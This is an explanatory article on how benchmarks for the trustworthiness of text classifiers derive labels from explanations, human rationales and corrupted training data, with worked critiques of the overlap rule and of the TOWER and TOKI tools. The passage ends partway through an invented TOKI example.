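# Building trustworthiness benchmarks without direct labels, and testing whether their proxies are valid

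## What is trustworthiness, and why is it rarely labelled directly?

Developers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Most benchmarks score something a person can check item by item, such as whether an answer is right. A trustworthiness benchmark aims to measure whether people would be right to rely on the system, which is harder to check. Few datasets record that judgement, so benchmark builders measure substitutes for it.

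A text classifier can reach the correct answer by relying on words that are largely irrelevant. In *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, Tung, Cho and colleagues (2024) gave an Amazon book review to a sentiment classifier, which sorts text into positive and negative. The reviewer had liked the back cover but found the story slow and was close to giving up on it. The classifier correctly labelled the review negative, with a probability of 0.999. The researchers then used an explanation method to find the words that had contributed most to this answer, which included "back", "the", "anything" and "through". These words have little to do with whether a book is good. When some of them were deleted, the classifier labelled the review positive, with a probability of 0.930, although "too slow", "rough patch" and "give up" were all still there. The classifier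 also labelled a happy customer's review of a garage-door part positive, with a probability of 0.990, but switched to negative, with a probability of 0.928, after the researchers added "back", "through" and "anything" (the garage door became a back door).

The first answer was correct and confident, but not trustworthy. It was correct because the review is negative. Confidence is the probability that a classifier attaches to its own answer, and here it was 0.999, close to the maximum of 1. However, the answer depended on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. Few people who knew this would want to use the classifier on other reviews.

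Confidence was a poor proxy for trustworthiness, though a convenient one because classifiers already output it, when Tung and colleagues compared the two on a benchmark of about 8,000 predictions with trustworthiness labels derived from human judgements. Depending on the dataset, 2% to 29% of the confident predictions (0.8 or higher) were untrustworthy, and 51% to 92% of the less confident ones were trustworthy. Most confident predictions were therefore trustworthy, but this is weak evidence for the proxy where most predictions are trustworthy anyway. In the dataset of software issue reports, 98% of all predictions were labelled trustworthy, so almost any way of picking predictions would have picked good ones. Confidence distinguished trustworthy from untrustworthy predictions little better than chance on most of the datasets and worse than chance on one.

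A robustness test did not catch the problem either. Such a test changes the wording in ways that should not matter to a human reader and checks whether the answer stays the same. The researchers altered the book review once with an automatic tool and once by hand, using synonyms, and the classifier answered "negative" both times. The hand-made version replaced "back", "through" and "anything", yet the probability stayed at 0.999, so the answer cannot have depended on those exact words alone.

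### Trust and trustworthiness

Tung and colleagues took their definition of trustworthiness from *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021). By this definition, a system is trustworthy to a person in a context if and only if it works properly in that context and the person would be justified in believing that it does. The person doesn't have to hold this belief yet, but the grounds for it have to be available.

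Trustworthiness is therefore a property of a system, while trust is a person's attitude to it, and either can exist without the other. Kästner and colleagues describe a judge who puts great trust in a racist program for assessing defendants, and an elderly driver who knows that the navigation system is reliable but still will not trust it. The definition also implies that a system can be trustworthy to one person but not to another. A new cancer detector may be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail, but not to the engineer's friend, an oncologist with no insight into how it works.

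*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) adds a test for whether trust has the right cause. A user's trust is warranted if it would rise when the system got better and fall when it got worse, with everything else unchanged. Trust that would not change is unwarranted, even if the system happens to be good.

In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that the literature uses "trustworthiness" both for an objective attribute of a system and for a person's perception of it. Scharowski and Perrig (2023) explain in *Distrust in (X)AI* that trust as an attitude calls for a questionnaire, whereas reliance is a behaviour that researchers can observe. Both kinds of data describe the users, so they are weak evidence about the system unless there is a separate reason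 to think the users judged it well. *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (2026), on language models in education, cites findings that measured and perceived trustworthiness can diverge.

Kästner and colleagues deliberately left "work properly" vague, remarking that a hiring system has to be fair to work properly, whether or not its requirements mention fairness. Other researchers and public bodies have listed specific properties. The European Commission's guidelines have seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and environmental well-being. The US standards institute NIST also has seven characteristics, including reliability, security and accountability, according to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey that compares several such frameworks. TrustLLM, a benchmark for language models, has eight dimensions: truthfulness,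 safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) tests language models on the first six.

The lists only partly overlap. Truthfulness comes first in the TrustLLM list but is not a heading in the European one, which includes environmental well-being where TrustLLM does not. There is also no obvious way to settle on one right list, because which dimensions matter "is a property of the deployment", as *Calibrating Trustworthiness* puts it. Two benchmarks with "trustworthiness" in their titles may therefore measure quite different things.

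### Why direct labels are scarce

A direct label records a judgement that a particular output or system is or is not trustworthy. Sentiment labels are easier to collect, because an annotator only has to read a review to assign one. To label a sentiment classifier's answer as trustworthy, the annotator would also have to know why the classifier gave it. The review does not contain that information, and even the programmers of such systems often cannot provide it. Annotators usually judge the answer together with an explanation from a separate tool instead, so any fault in the explanation also affects the label.

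The label also needs to specify a person and a context, so a single yes-or-no label for each system is not enough. The engineer and the oncologist would label the cancer detector differently, and neither would be mistaken. The context varies even more with general-purpose systems. Scharowski and Perrig give the example of someone who trusts a language model to write an email but distrusts it to write code or play chess.

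Direct labels are also expensive to collect. Tung and colleagues describe manual checking of explanations as slow, error-prone and impossible to scale. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that companies usually buy even ordinary labels from outside firms, which can be costly. Judging reasoning requires better-qualified people. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues point out that lay people who don't know what good reasoning looks like in a specialised task cannot assess it, however simple the model is to read. Labelling a medical classifier's reasoning therefore means paying clinicians.

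Some failures can't be labelled in advance because they appear only once the system is in use. Developers normally test a classifier on examples held out from the same collection they train it on. Tung and colleagues discuss a classifier that looks for signs of mental illness in social media posts and may depend on clues such as the forum's tag, the writer's job or a mention of Christmas. The held-out posts contain the same clues, so the classifier scores well in testing but later makes mistakes on posts without them. Data from real use would show these mistakes, but such data may arrive without correct answers, as Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues observe, and nobody can choose which cases they cover.

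### The oracle problem

Software testers have long faced a version of this difficulty. When they run a program on a test input, they need a way to decide whether the output is acceptable. They call this a test oracle, a term that dates from 1978. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. For 1900 it returns "false", which is correct, but only someone who knows the rule about centuries can tell. The oracle problem is that for most real programs, no one knows the right outputs in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work.

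Testers can partly work around this problem in several ways. They can check a condition that every correct output must meet, such as that a leap year is divisible by 4. They can also compare two related runs, or run two programs that ought to agree and treat any disagreement as a possible bug. These methods don't need the full set of right answers, but they can't guarantee that an output is right. In their survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define an ideal "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, but say it is unknowable in all but trivial cases. When automatic methods aren't enough, a person has to judge the output.

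Tung and colleagues extend the idea to trustworthiness. Their trustworthiness oracle is a procedure that takes an input, the classifier's answer and an explanation of that answer, and returns "trustworthy" or "untrustworthy". They apply it only to correct answers because they consider the error itself more urgent to investigate when an answer is wrong.

Mughal and Bilal ask what one would point to in defending the verdict of a software oracle that involves a language model. A verdict about a leap year can be defended by pointing to the calendar rule. But in just over half of the 83 studies they reviewed, the oracle reached its verdict with no written specification. They also warn that the term "LLM-as-a-judge", which refers to having a language model grade outputs, describes how a verdict is reached but gives no reason to believe it. Verdicts about trustworthiness are harder to defend than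 most, since a written specification of good reasoning rarely exists and the people concerned may not agree on one. Even for ordinary software, *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls the assumption of a single true oracle unreasonable, because engineers may disagree about what behaviour is correct.

### How LIME finds the words behind an answer

The important words in the Amazon review came from LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It produces a feature attribution, an explanation that scores each part of the input, here each word, by its influence on the output. LIME needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It works as follows:

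1. Make many altered copies of the text by deleting words at random. Tung and colleagues used 5,000 copies for each text.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and note the probability it gives.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original text, so that lightly edited copies count for more.
4. Fit a simple linear model, which estimates the probability by adding up a score for each word present, and limit it to a small number of words.

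LIME chooses the word scores that minimise the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all the copies, where f(z) is the classifier's probability for a copy z, g(z) is the simple model's estimate and π(z) is the weight for closeness. These scores are the explanation, and a large positive score means that the word raised the classifier's probability for its answer.

Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and was right on 94% of held-out posts. Using LIME, they found that it depended on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy on this collection was therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on any other.

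LIME's linear model describes the classifier only near one text, and if the classifier is too non-linear even there, no short list of word scores will describe it well. The altered copies of the text that LIME uses are also a random sample, which is one of several reasons why *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats LIME's output as uncertain. A label based on a LIME explanation is therefore uncertain too.

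### Plausibility, faithfulness and proxies

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two ways an explanation can be good. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's output. If a tool had explained the verdict on the book review by highlighting "too slow" and "give up", the explanation would have been highly plausible. It would also have been unfaithful if the classifier had actually used "back" and "through". According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was correct.

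People can judge an explanation's plausibility by looking at it, but not its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not have needed it. For the same reason, they say, no one can supply labels for faithfulness, and a human rating of an explanation measures its plausibility even if the rating is labelled "faithfulness".

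Plausibility is thus an obvious candidate for a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the thing one cares about. Proxies are unavoidable in this field, and some are bad. For example, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues point out that a polished app interface tends to accompany a capable model, because well-funded teams can pay for both. Choosing between products by appearance might therefore work reasonably well for a while. But the interface doesn't make the predictions accurate, so a company that spends its money only on design will have a good-looking product with a poor model, and someone judging by appearance won't be able to tell.

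Psychologists, who have long had to measure qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, would say that such a measure lacks construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the abstract quality it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies it to language-model benchmarks and lists several kinds of evidence for it, including whether a score correlates with tests of similar qualities and only with those.

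It is fair to ask whether Tung and colleagues' own definition has construct validity. They call a prediction trustworthy if it is correct and the reasoning behind it is plausible. Kästner and colleagues had required that a system work properly and that a person have good grounds for believing it does. Tung and colleagues replace working properly in a context with correctness on one input, and good grounds with plausible reasoning. This makes labelling possible but has a limitation. They partly acknowledge it when they write that a model is not necessarily trustworthy even if most of its observed predictions are.

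## How does a benchmark derive trustworthiness labels from explanations?

Tung and colleagues' benchmark contains 8,086 correct predictions by text classifiers, each labelled "trustworthy" or "untrustworthy". People judged trustworthiness directly for only 245 of them (3%). Tung and colleagues derived the other 7,841 labels from existing data in which people had guessed a classifier's output, marked words in a text or scored an explanation. Altogether, they used five sources and four labelling rules.

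| Source | What people did | What decides the label | What this measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong's data | Guessed the classifier's output | Whether they could guess it, and how confidently | Predictability |
| CAMS (posts about mental health) | Marked words in the post | Share of the explanation's words that people had also marked, with a cut at 0.5 | Overlap with human reasons |
| HateXplain (hateful and offensive posts) | Marked words in the post | The same share, with the same cut | Overlap with human reasons |
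| Issues (software issue reports) | Scored the explanation | Scores for "related" and "unambiguous" | Relevance and clarity |
| Tung and colleagues' own predictions | Judged trustworthiness | The judgement itself | Overall verdict |

Each rule is a reasonable way to get a label from the available data, but a prediction could pass one rule and fail another. The benchmark can't show how often this would happen, because each prediction gets its label from only one rule.

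### Guesses, scores and verdicts

Dong's data come from paid online crowdworkers who tried to guess a classifier's answer from an explanation. The trustworthiness label depends on whether they guessed correctly and how confident they were. This makes sense because if an explanation shows that the classifier relied on "boring" and "too slow", a reader can expect it to call the review negative.

However, a guess can be right for reasons that have nothing to do with the explanation. Anyone who reads the whole Amazon review about the slow book will guess "negative", even if the highlighted words are "back" and "through", because the review is obviously negative and classifiers usually get obvious cases right. A bad classifier can also be predictable. If it calls every post that mentions Muslims hateful, people will soon guess its output very confidently.

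For the software issue reports, reviewers scored the explanations themselves, so the label is closer to a judgement of the classifier's reasons. But "related" and "unambiguous" are separate qualities. Suppose a classifier has to pick out bug reports. "Crash" is related to bugs and hard to read any other way, but "button" could just as easily appear in a feature request, so a reviewer might well call it ambiguous. Classifiers can use words together, so "button" could still be a good reason for the answer when it appears with "unresponsive". A low clarity score may therefore reflect the format of the explanation, a list of single words, more than any fault in the classifier.

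Only the 245 direct judgements are about trustworthiness itself. They still rely on explanations from a separate tool, but they don't require converting a score for something else into a trustworthiness label. Because they are such a small part of the total, an oracle's overall score on the benchmark would mostly reflect how well it reproduced the derived labels.

### Where the marked words come from

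The labels for CAMS and HateXplain depend on human rationales, the words or phrases that a person marks in a text to justify a label. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko introduced the idea in 2007, according to *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020). They originally used rationales for training. Annotators highlighted the parts of a text that supported their decision, and the researchers used the highlights to improve a sentiment classifier. Several collections of rationales now exist, including one of movie reviews, one of tweets with positive and negative sentiment, and HateBRXplain, which has 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians.

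HateXplain has 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network. Mathew and colleagues tested 621 crowdworkers on 20 posts each and kept 253 of them. Three people then classified each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority decided. In 919 cases all three chose a different class, and the researchers left those posts out of their analysis. If the majority found a post hateful or offensive, two or three people highlighted words that could justify the class. They marked about 5.5 tokens per post on average, while the average post in the whole collection had 23.4. (A token is a word or a similar small unit of text.)

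Mathew and colleagues tried to have the original annotators do the highlighting, but this wasn't always possible, so some people highlighted words to justify a label they had not chosen themselves. Annotators marked words that could justify the label, but they weren't asked to mark every word that a classifier might reasonably use. A rationale therefore gives some good reasons for a label, but using it to test trustworthiness assumes that it gives nearly all of them.

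It is hard to point to the words that make a post harmless, and annotators did not have to mark any in the 7,814 normal posts. The overlap rule does not work for these posts, because no explanation can overlap with an empty set. Neutral tweets in the sentiment collection have the same problem, so *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) leaves them out of its main experiments. Overlap labels can therefore help someone check why a classifier flags a post, but not why it doesn't flag one. This is a large gap for a moderation system, since missed threats are among the things people would most want to investigate.

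### The overlap rule and its ceiling

The rule for CAMS and HateXplain compares two sets of words. E contains the words in the explanation of the classifier's answer, and G contains the words that people marked. The score is called precision:

precision = |E ∩ G| / |E|

The numerator is the number of words in both sets, and the denominator is the total number of words in the explanation. A precision of 1 means people had marked every word in the explanation, and 0 means they had marked none. The label depends on whether the precision is above or below 0.5.

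The rule gives sensible results in this invented example. A post reads "My neighbour is a lazy idiot and should keep his mouth shut", and the people who justified the label "offensive" marked six words, "lazy idiot" and "keep his mouth shut". If the explanation consists of "neighbour", "lazy", "idiot", "mouth" and "shut", four of its five words are marked, so its precision is 0.8 and the prediction counts as trustworthy. If the explanation consists of "my", "neighbour", "is", "a" and "idiot", only "idiot" is marked, so its precision is 0.2 and the prediction counts as untrustworthy.

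The labeling method goes wrong when the explanation is long and the human rationale is short. If the explanation has ten words and people marked four, precision is at most 4/10, or 0.4, even when all four marked words appear in the explanation. The prediction is then labeled untrustworthy, however well the classifier reasoned. In general, precision cannot exceed |G| / |E| when the explanation has more words than people marked. If people marked fewer than half as many words as the explanation contains, the prediction is labeled untrustworthy regardless of which words the classifier used.

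For a HateXplain post with the average number of marked tokens, an explanation of 11 or more words could not reach 0.5. Many posts will have fewer marked tokens than that. If a post is hateful because of a single slur and people marked only that word, any explanation of three or more words fails, even if it ranks the slur first. How often the ceiling decides a label depends on how many words the explanations contain. The user sets this number in LIME, the method that found the words behind the Amazon verdict. The same classifier and post could therefore get "trustworthy" with a two-word explanation and "untrustworthy" with a ten-word one.

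Long rationales create the opposite problem, because an explanation can pass the cut-off by chance. People marked about 5.5 of the 23.4 tokens in an average HateXplain post, so words picked at random would have a precision of about 0.23. A score of 0.5 is about twice that, which is at least some evidence that the explanation has merit. But if people marked 12 words in a 20-word post, random words would score 0.6 on average, and an explanation with no merit would usually pass. The same cut-off is therefore much easier to pass on some posts than on others.

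One problem is that precision counts every word in the explanation equally. Suppose the people in the example had marked only "lazy" and "idiot", and the five words in the first explanation had influence scores of 0.70 for "idiot", 0.10 for "lazy" and 0.02 for each of the others. The precision would be 0.4, a fail, although the two marked words account for 93% of the total influence on the answer. DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, describes several alternatives in its catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations. One adds up the influence scores of the marked words. Another, the "pointing game", checks only whether the most influential words are among the marked ones. Precision cannot exceed 0.4 here because only two of the five words are marked, but neither alternative has that limit.

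I would not recommend the simpler fix of dividing by the size of the smaller set. An explanation containing all four marked words would then score 1 even if it also had six others, and those six might include words like "back" and "through" from the case, which a trustworthiness test is supposed to catch.

The labels also depend on the cut-off. A five-word explanation can have only six possible scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so matching three marked words instead of two changes its label from "untrustworthy" to "trustworthy". A cut-off of 0.5 is a natural choice, but trustworthiness itself doesn't change when half the words match. Anyone who has the explanations and the marked words can recompute the labels with cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7, without new annotation, to check whether the ranking of the oracles under test changes.

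### Disagreement between annotators

Several people mark each post, and they mark different words, so building the set G also requires choosing which marked words to include. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreement on the HateXplain rationales is only 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement is 0.62 in HateBRXplain, which two experts marked.

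There are two obvious ways to combine the markings. A majority vote keeps the words that most annotators marked, and a union keeps every word that anyone marked. Suppose that three people had marked the post about the neighbour as follows:

- The first marked "lazy idiot".
- The second marked "idiot".
- The third marked "lazy idiot" and "keep his mouth shut".

The union has six words, and the explanation with "neighbour", "lazy", "idiot", "mouth" and "shut" scores 0.8 against it. The majority vote leaves only "lazy" and "idiot", so the same explanation scores 0.4, and no five-word explanation could pass. The third annotator would also fail, with a precision of 0.33, because only two of that person's six words remain after the vote. The majority rule would therefore label this annotator untrustworthy, even though they gave the right label and could explain why.

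Muscato and colleagues found that the choice can matter a great deal. They trained classifiers to attend to the words that people had marked, then compared the classifiers' attention with human rationales. When they switched from majority to union rationales with one training method on HateXplain, accuracy hardly changed (0.704 and 0.703). However, a score for overlap above a fixed threshold rose from 0.141 to 0.495, while a score for ranking marked words above unmarked ones fell from 0.745 to 0.239. Both scores are supposed to measure plausibility, but which version is better depends on the score used.

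With a second training method, Muscato and colleagues also tried random words in place of the human rationales. On HateXplain, the overlap score was 0.557 with random words and 0.539 with majority rationales. They used a single random seed, so the small difference means little, but one would expect random words to score much lower. They did on the Portuguese data, where the score was 0.373 with random words and 0.716 with majority rationales. The overlap score therefore seems to reflect human reasons in the Portuguese data, but not clearly in HateXplain.

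Muscato and colleagues favour "soft" rationales, which give each word a value based on how many people marked it. This preserves disagreement that a majority vote would discard. Soft rationales would suit a benchmark that reported a degree of plausibility, but a benchmark with yes-or-no labels would still need a cutoff.

### When overlap is misleading

Even a long rationale on which everyone agrees may leave out good reasons, and a classifier that used one of them would score lower for it. DFKI points out that models can find valid reasons that people did not provide. Partly for this reason, it considers comparison with human annotations less reliable than comparison with artificial data that have one known right reason.

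A classifier's explanations can also overlap with human rationales when its reasons are bad. The three most common content words in the HateXplain rationales for hate speech appear in 30% of all hateful posts. Two are slurs and the third is "moslems". For offensive posts, the top three include "white". These words may be a fair part of the justification for a particular post's label. But a classifier that treats any mention of Muslims as a sign of hatred would also rely on "moslems", and its explanations would overlap with the rationales on posts that really are hateful. Mathew and colleagues warn that classifiers may call comments toxic merely because they mention groups that are often attacked. A trustworthiness label ought to expose this kind of spurious correlation, but the overlap rule could label these explanations trustworthy.

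The choice of classifier may bias the labels further. The benchmark links to a HateXplain model, Hate-speech-CNERG's *bert-base-uncased-hatexplain-rationale-two*, whose training data included human rationales. It then scores the model's explanations against the same kind of rationales. These explanations probably overlap with the marked words more than an ordinary classifier's would, so the results may not carry over to classifiers trained without rationales.

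A low overlap score can be read as evidence against either the explanation method or the classifier's prediction. Researchers usually compute overlap to grade explanation methods. DFKI describes the central assumption of such tests as the idea that an accurate prediction implies the intended reasons. On that assumption, a classifier that was right must have used roughly the words that people would use, so an explanation that shows other words is a bad one. Tung and colleagues instead take the explanation as a guide to what the classifier did, so they count a low overlap against the prediction. If the classifier and the explanation method might both be at fault, the overlap score alone can't settle which one is.

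### Why the benchmark has only correct predictions

Leaving out wrong predictions makes the overlap rule easier to apply. The annotators marked words that justify the class they chose, so when a classifier labels a hateful post "normal", there is no rationale for "normal" to compare its explanation with. Fan and colleagues, whom DFKI cites, recommend using only predictions that are both correct and sufficiently confident, to separate the quality of the explanation from the accuracy of the model. Tung and colleagues kept less confident predictions, which allowed them to test confidence as a proxy.

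The drawback is that the benchmark has no cases in which a classifier gives plausible reasons for a wrong answer. For example, Mathew and colleagues show a post that their annotators considered hate speech but that the language model BERT classified as merely offensive, although it had relied on several of the words that people had marked. An oracle given only the words BERT relied on might well label this prediction trustworthy. Someone using the oracle on new texts, without knowing which answers are correct, would often meet such cases and could not predict from a good benchmark score how well the oracle would handle them.

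In HateXplain, a prediction is correct if it matches the label chosen by most of a post's three annotators. If two annotators call a post offensive and one calls it hateful, a classifier that predicts "hateful" is wrong, so the filter removes its prediction. Posts on which all three disagree have no majority label, so no prediction about them can be correct. The filter therefore removes many of the contested posts, where people perhaps most want to know whether a classifier's reasons are good.

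### Too few untrustworthy cases

Of the 245 predictions with direct labels, 226 are trustworthy and 19 are not. An oracle that called every prediction trustworthy would be 92% accurate on this set but would find none of the untrustworthy ones. Accuracy is therefore nearly useless here, and the important measure is how many of the 19 untrustworthy predictions an oracle finds.

It is difficult to judge an oracle from 19 cases, because each case changes its success rate by more than 5 percentage points. An oracle that found 10 of the 19 would have a success rate of 53%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 73%. Two oracles would have to differ a lot before anyone could be sure that one was better.

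Labeling mistakes also distort the results more when one class is so small. If annotators had wrongly labeled four predictions untrustworthy, fewer than 2% of the 245, a perfect oracle would appear to miss 21% of the untrustworthy ones. The derived labels offer many more untrustworthy cases, but some may be labeled that way only because the human rationale was short.

More direct labels would help, and other researchers have begun to publish some for newer systems. *Untrustworthiness in LLM-based Vulnerability Repair* (2026) comes with labelled trustworthiness datasets for security fixes written by language models. For text classifiers, a useful next step would be to look for untrustworthy predictions deliberately, for example by training classifiers on data with a known spurious correlation, rather than relying on the 19 found among 245. The proportion of untrustworthy predictions would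 then differ from that in ordinary use, but there would be enough of them to compare oracles.

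## Can software judge whether an explanation is plausible?

Checking explanations by hand is slow, and people directly judged only 245 of the predictions in Tung and colleagues' benchmark. A program that could recognise a plausible explanation would let developers check many more. Two programs, TOWER from 2024 and the later TOKI, attempt this for text classifiers by checking whether the words behind the classifier's answer are related in meaning to the name of the class. If a classifier files an article under "sport", for example, "goalkeeper" is related to the class name and "Tuesday" is not. This is a narrower test than whether a person would find the explanation reasonable.

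### How TOWER works

To measure relatedness, TOWER uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers. An embedding method learns these numbers from a large collection of text, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. The usual measure of how close two lists a and b are is their cosine similarity:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A value near 1 means that the two words have very similar uses, and a value near 0 suggests no connection.

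TOWER reaches a verdict in four steps:

1. Run LIME on the classifier's answer and keep the five or ten most important words.
2. Compare each word with the class name using five embedding methods. Each method has a threshold above which it counts the word as related. It can also answer "undefined" if the similarity is too close to the threshold.
3. Combine the five answers into one result for each word.
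4. Combine the words into a verdict on the prediction: trustworthy, untrustworthy or undefined.

Suppose the explanation has two words. All the methods classify the first as related to the class name, so it scores 1 for "related" and 0 for "unrelated" and "undefined". The second scores 0, 0.8 and 0.2 for the same categories. The averages are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which narrowly favours "trustworthy". TOWER can also apply a more lenient rule that accepts the prediction if at least one word is related, on the theory that people may need only one good reason to trust it.

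Choices like these gave TOWER 96 possible configurations. The usual way to pick the best is to test them all on labelled examples, but hardly any existed.

### Tuning on corrupted data

TOWER's developers got around this by assuming that a classifier trained on corrupted data gives less trustworthy explanations, and that more corruption makes them worse. A good configuration should then give lower scores as the corruption increases. They trained about 1,600 models, using four simple types of classifier and five datasets, and corrupted 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training examples in one of four ways:

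- **Bias:** add a random Wikipedia sentence to the end of the text, always the same one for a given class, so that the sentence gives away the answer.
- **Wrong labels:** assign the text to a different class at random.
- **Deleted words:** remove 30% to 70% of the words.
- **Headers and footers:** put back the irrelevant parts of newsgroup posts, which included the words that Ribeiro and colleagues had caught a classifier using.

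For each set of models, the developers fitted a straight line to TOWER's scores at the five levels. A slope of −0.428 means that the score fell by 0.428 between clean and fully corrupted training data. These are some of the slopes for the configuration they chose, along with averages calculated from all their results:

| Classifier and data | Bias | Wrong labels | Deleted words | Headers and footers |
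|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, newsgroup posts | −0.428 | −0.118 | +0.220 | −0.129 |
| Random forest, newsgroup posts | −0.467 | −0.220 | −0.014 | −0.101 |
| Random forest, tweets by emotion | −0.514 | −0.320 | −0.008 | Newsgroups only |
| Naive Bayes, film reviews | −0.070 | −0.030 | −0.037 | Newsgroups only |
| Average of all results | −0.31 | −0.20 | +0.02 | −0.07 |

TOWER's score responded strongly to bias but, on average, not at all to deleted words, which is roughly what one would expect from its design. A random Wikipedia sentence is full of words unrelated to the class name, and TOWER is built to detect such words. Deleting words adds no such false clues, and a classifier can still learn that "goalkeeper" goes with sport from the texts where the word remains.

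The slopes for wrong labels are harder to interpret. For the other kinds of corruption, the developers compared only texts that the models classified correctly at every level. They couldn't do this for wrong labels, because a model trained entirely on wrong labels gets nothing right. Part of the fall in the score may therefore come from TOWER scoring different texts at different levels.

The developers chose the configuration using only the bias results, because different ways of calculating the slope agreed most closely on them. So although they started with four kinds of corruption, they tuned TOWER to detect one artificial kind of spurious correlation.

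### How TOWER compared with people

The developers then tested this configuration on explanations from pretrained models, which are closer to what companies use. Three of the developers labelled the explanations. Each first guessed the class of a text, to make sure they read it properly, then saw the ten most important words and judged the explanation. Two people labelled each case, and a third settled disagreements. Of 501 cases, they discarded 139 because someone had guessed the wrong class, 15 because nobody agreed and 19 by mistake. Of the remaining 328, they had labelled 293 trustworthy, 21 untrustworthy and 14 undefined.

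TOWER did badly on the untrustworthy cases. It found only 10 of the 21 predictions that humans had labeled untrustworthy (recall 0.48), and only 14% of the predictions it flagged were among them (precision 0.14). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.21 out of 1.

The developers' description of the errors is easy to misread. They counted 63 cases in which TOWER and the people gave opposite verdicts, and wrote that 60 of these were "falsely labelled trustworthy". This sounds as if TOWER had approved 60 bad explanations, but there were only 21 bad explanations in the set and TOWER had caught 10 of them. The 60 must be cases that people found trustworthy and TOWER flagged. The reported scores and error counts imply the following confusion matrix, which compares the human labels with TOWER's verdicts:

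| Human label | TOWER: trustworthy | TOWER: untrustworthy | TOWER: undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy (293) | About 117 | 60 | About 116 |
| Untrustworthy (21) | 3 | 10 | 8 |

TOWER's main fault was therefore false alarms. Someone who reviewed its flags would have found about six good explanations for every bad one. The flags were somewhat informative, since TOWER flagged 48% of the untrustworthy predictions and only 20% of the trustworthy ones, but they were too often wrong to rely on. Precision could differ in ordinary use, because the developers had picked the cases so that each of TOWER's three verdicts made up roughly a third of them.

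### Is corrupted data a good proxy?

The TOWER paper concludes that noise may not be a good approximation of untrustworthiness. Its result is evidence for this, because the configuration that responded best to corruption agreed poorly with people. But the evidence isn't conclusive, since the models also changed between tuning and testing, from simple classifiers to pretrained ones, and perhaps no configuration of TOWER would have done well. A better test would run all 96 configurations on the 328 human-labelled cases. If the configurations that responded most to corruption also agreed most with people, corruption would be a useful guide for tuning even though the tool was weak.

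A more basic problem with the proxy is that corruption affects a whole model, while a trustworthiness label applies to a single prediction. Whether its training data is biased or clean, a model can get some texts right for good reasons and others for bad ones. A drop in TOWER's average score therefore shows that it gives more bad verdicts to the corrupted models, but not that it gives them to the untrustworthy predictions.

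The developers suspected that vague class names were partly to blame, since it is hard to say which words are related to "positive". They pointed out that 32 of the 63 opposite verdicts (51%) came from three review datasets whose classes are "positive" and "negative". But these datasets also supplied 151 of the 328 cases (46%), so this is weak evidence that vague names made opposite verdicts more likely.

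### How TOKI finds keywords

TOKI compares words with a list of keywords instead of a single class name. The reason is that some good words are only indirectly related to the class. "Extension" may not seem close to "computer", but it is close to "file", which is. TOKI builds the list from the classifier's own explanations, as follows:

1. Explain the classifier's correct answers on its training data, using LIME or a similar method.
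2. For each class c, put all the words from these explanations into a pool, W. Record each word's average importance.
3. Group the words in W into clusters by their cosine similarity.
4. Keep a cluster if sim(m, c) ≥ θ, where m is the average embedding of its words and θ is a threshold. The words in these clusters are the keywords, K. The rest of the pool is F.

Choosing the threshold θ doesn't require any trustworthiness labels. Tung and colleagues took about 32,000 pairs of synonyms from a dictionary and 32,000 random pairs of words, and chose the value that best balanced the errors in telling the two groups apart.

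To judge a new prediction, TOKI takes each word w in its explanation and finds the most similar word in the pool. If that word is a keyword, r(w) = 1, and otherwise r(w) = 0. It then adds up the importance scores s of the related and unrelated words separately:

R = Σ s × r(w)

U = Σ s × (1 − r(w))

The prediction is trustworthy if R ≥ U. Six embedding methods vote on which words are keywords and which words in the new explanation are related.

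Here is an invented example for the class "computer". The pool contains "file", "folder", "extension", "thanks", "regards" and "Monday". The first three form a cluster whose average similarity to "computer" is above the threshold, so they become keywords, even though "extension" might have failed alone. The other words do not. The classifier now labels a message "computer", and LIME gives three words:

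| Word | Importance | Most similar word in the pool | Related? |
|---|---|---|---|
| document | 0.30 | file | Yes |
| thanks | 0.20 | thanks | No |
| Tuesday | 0.15 | Monday | No |

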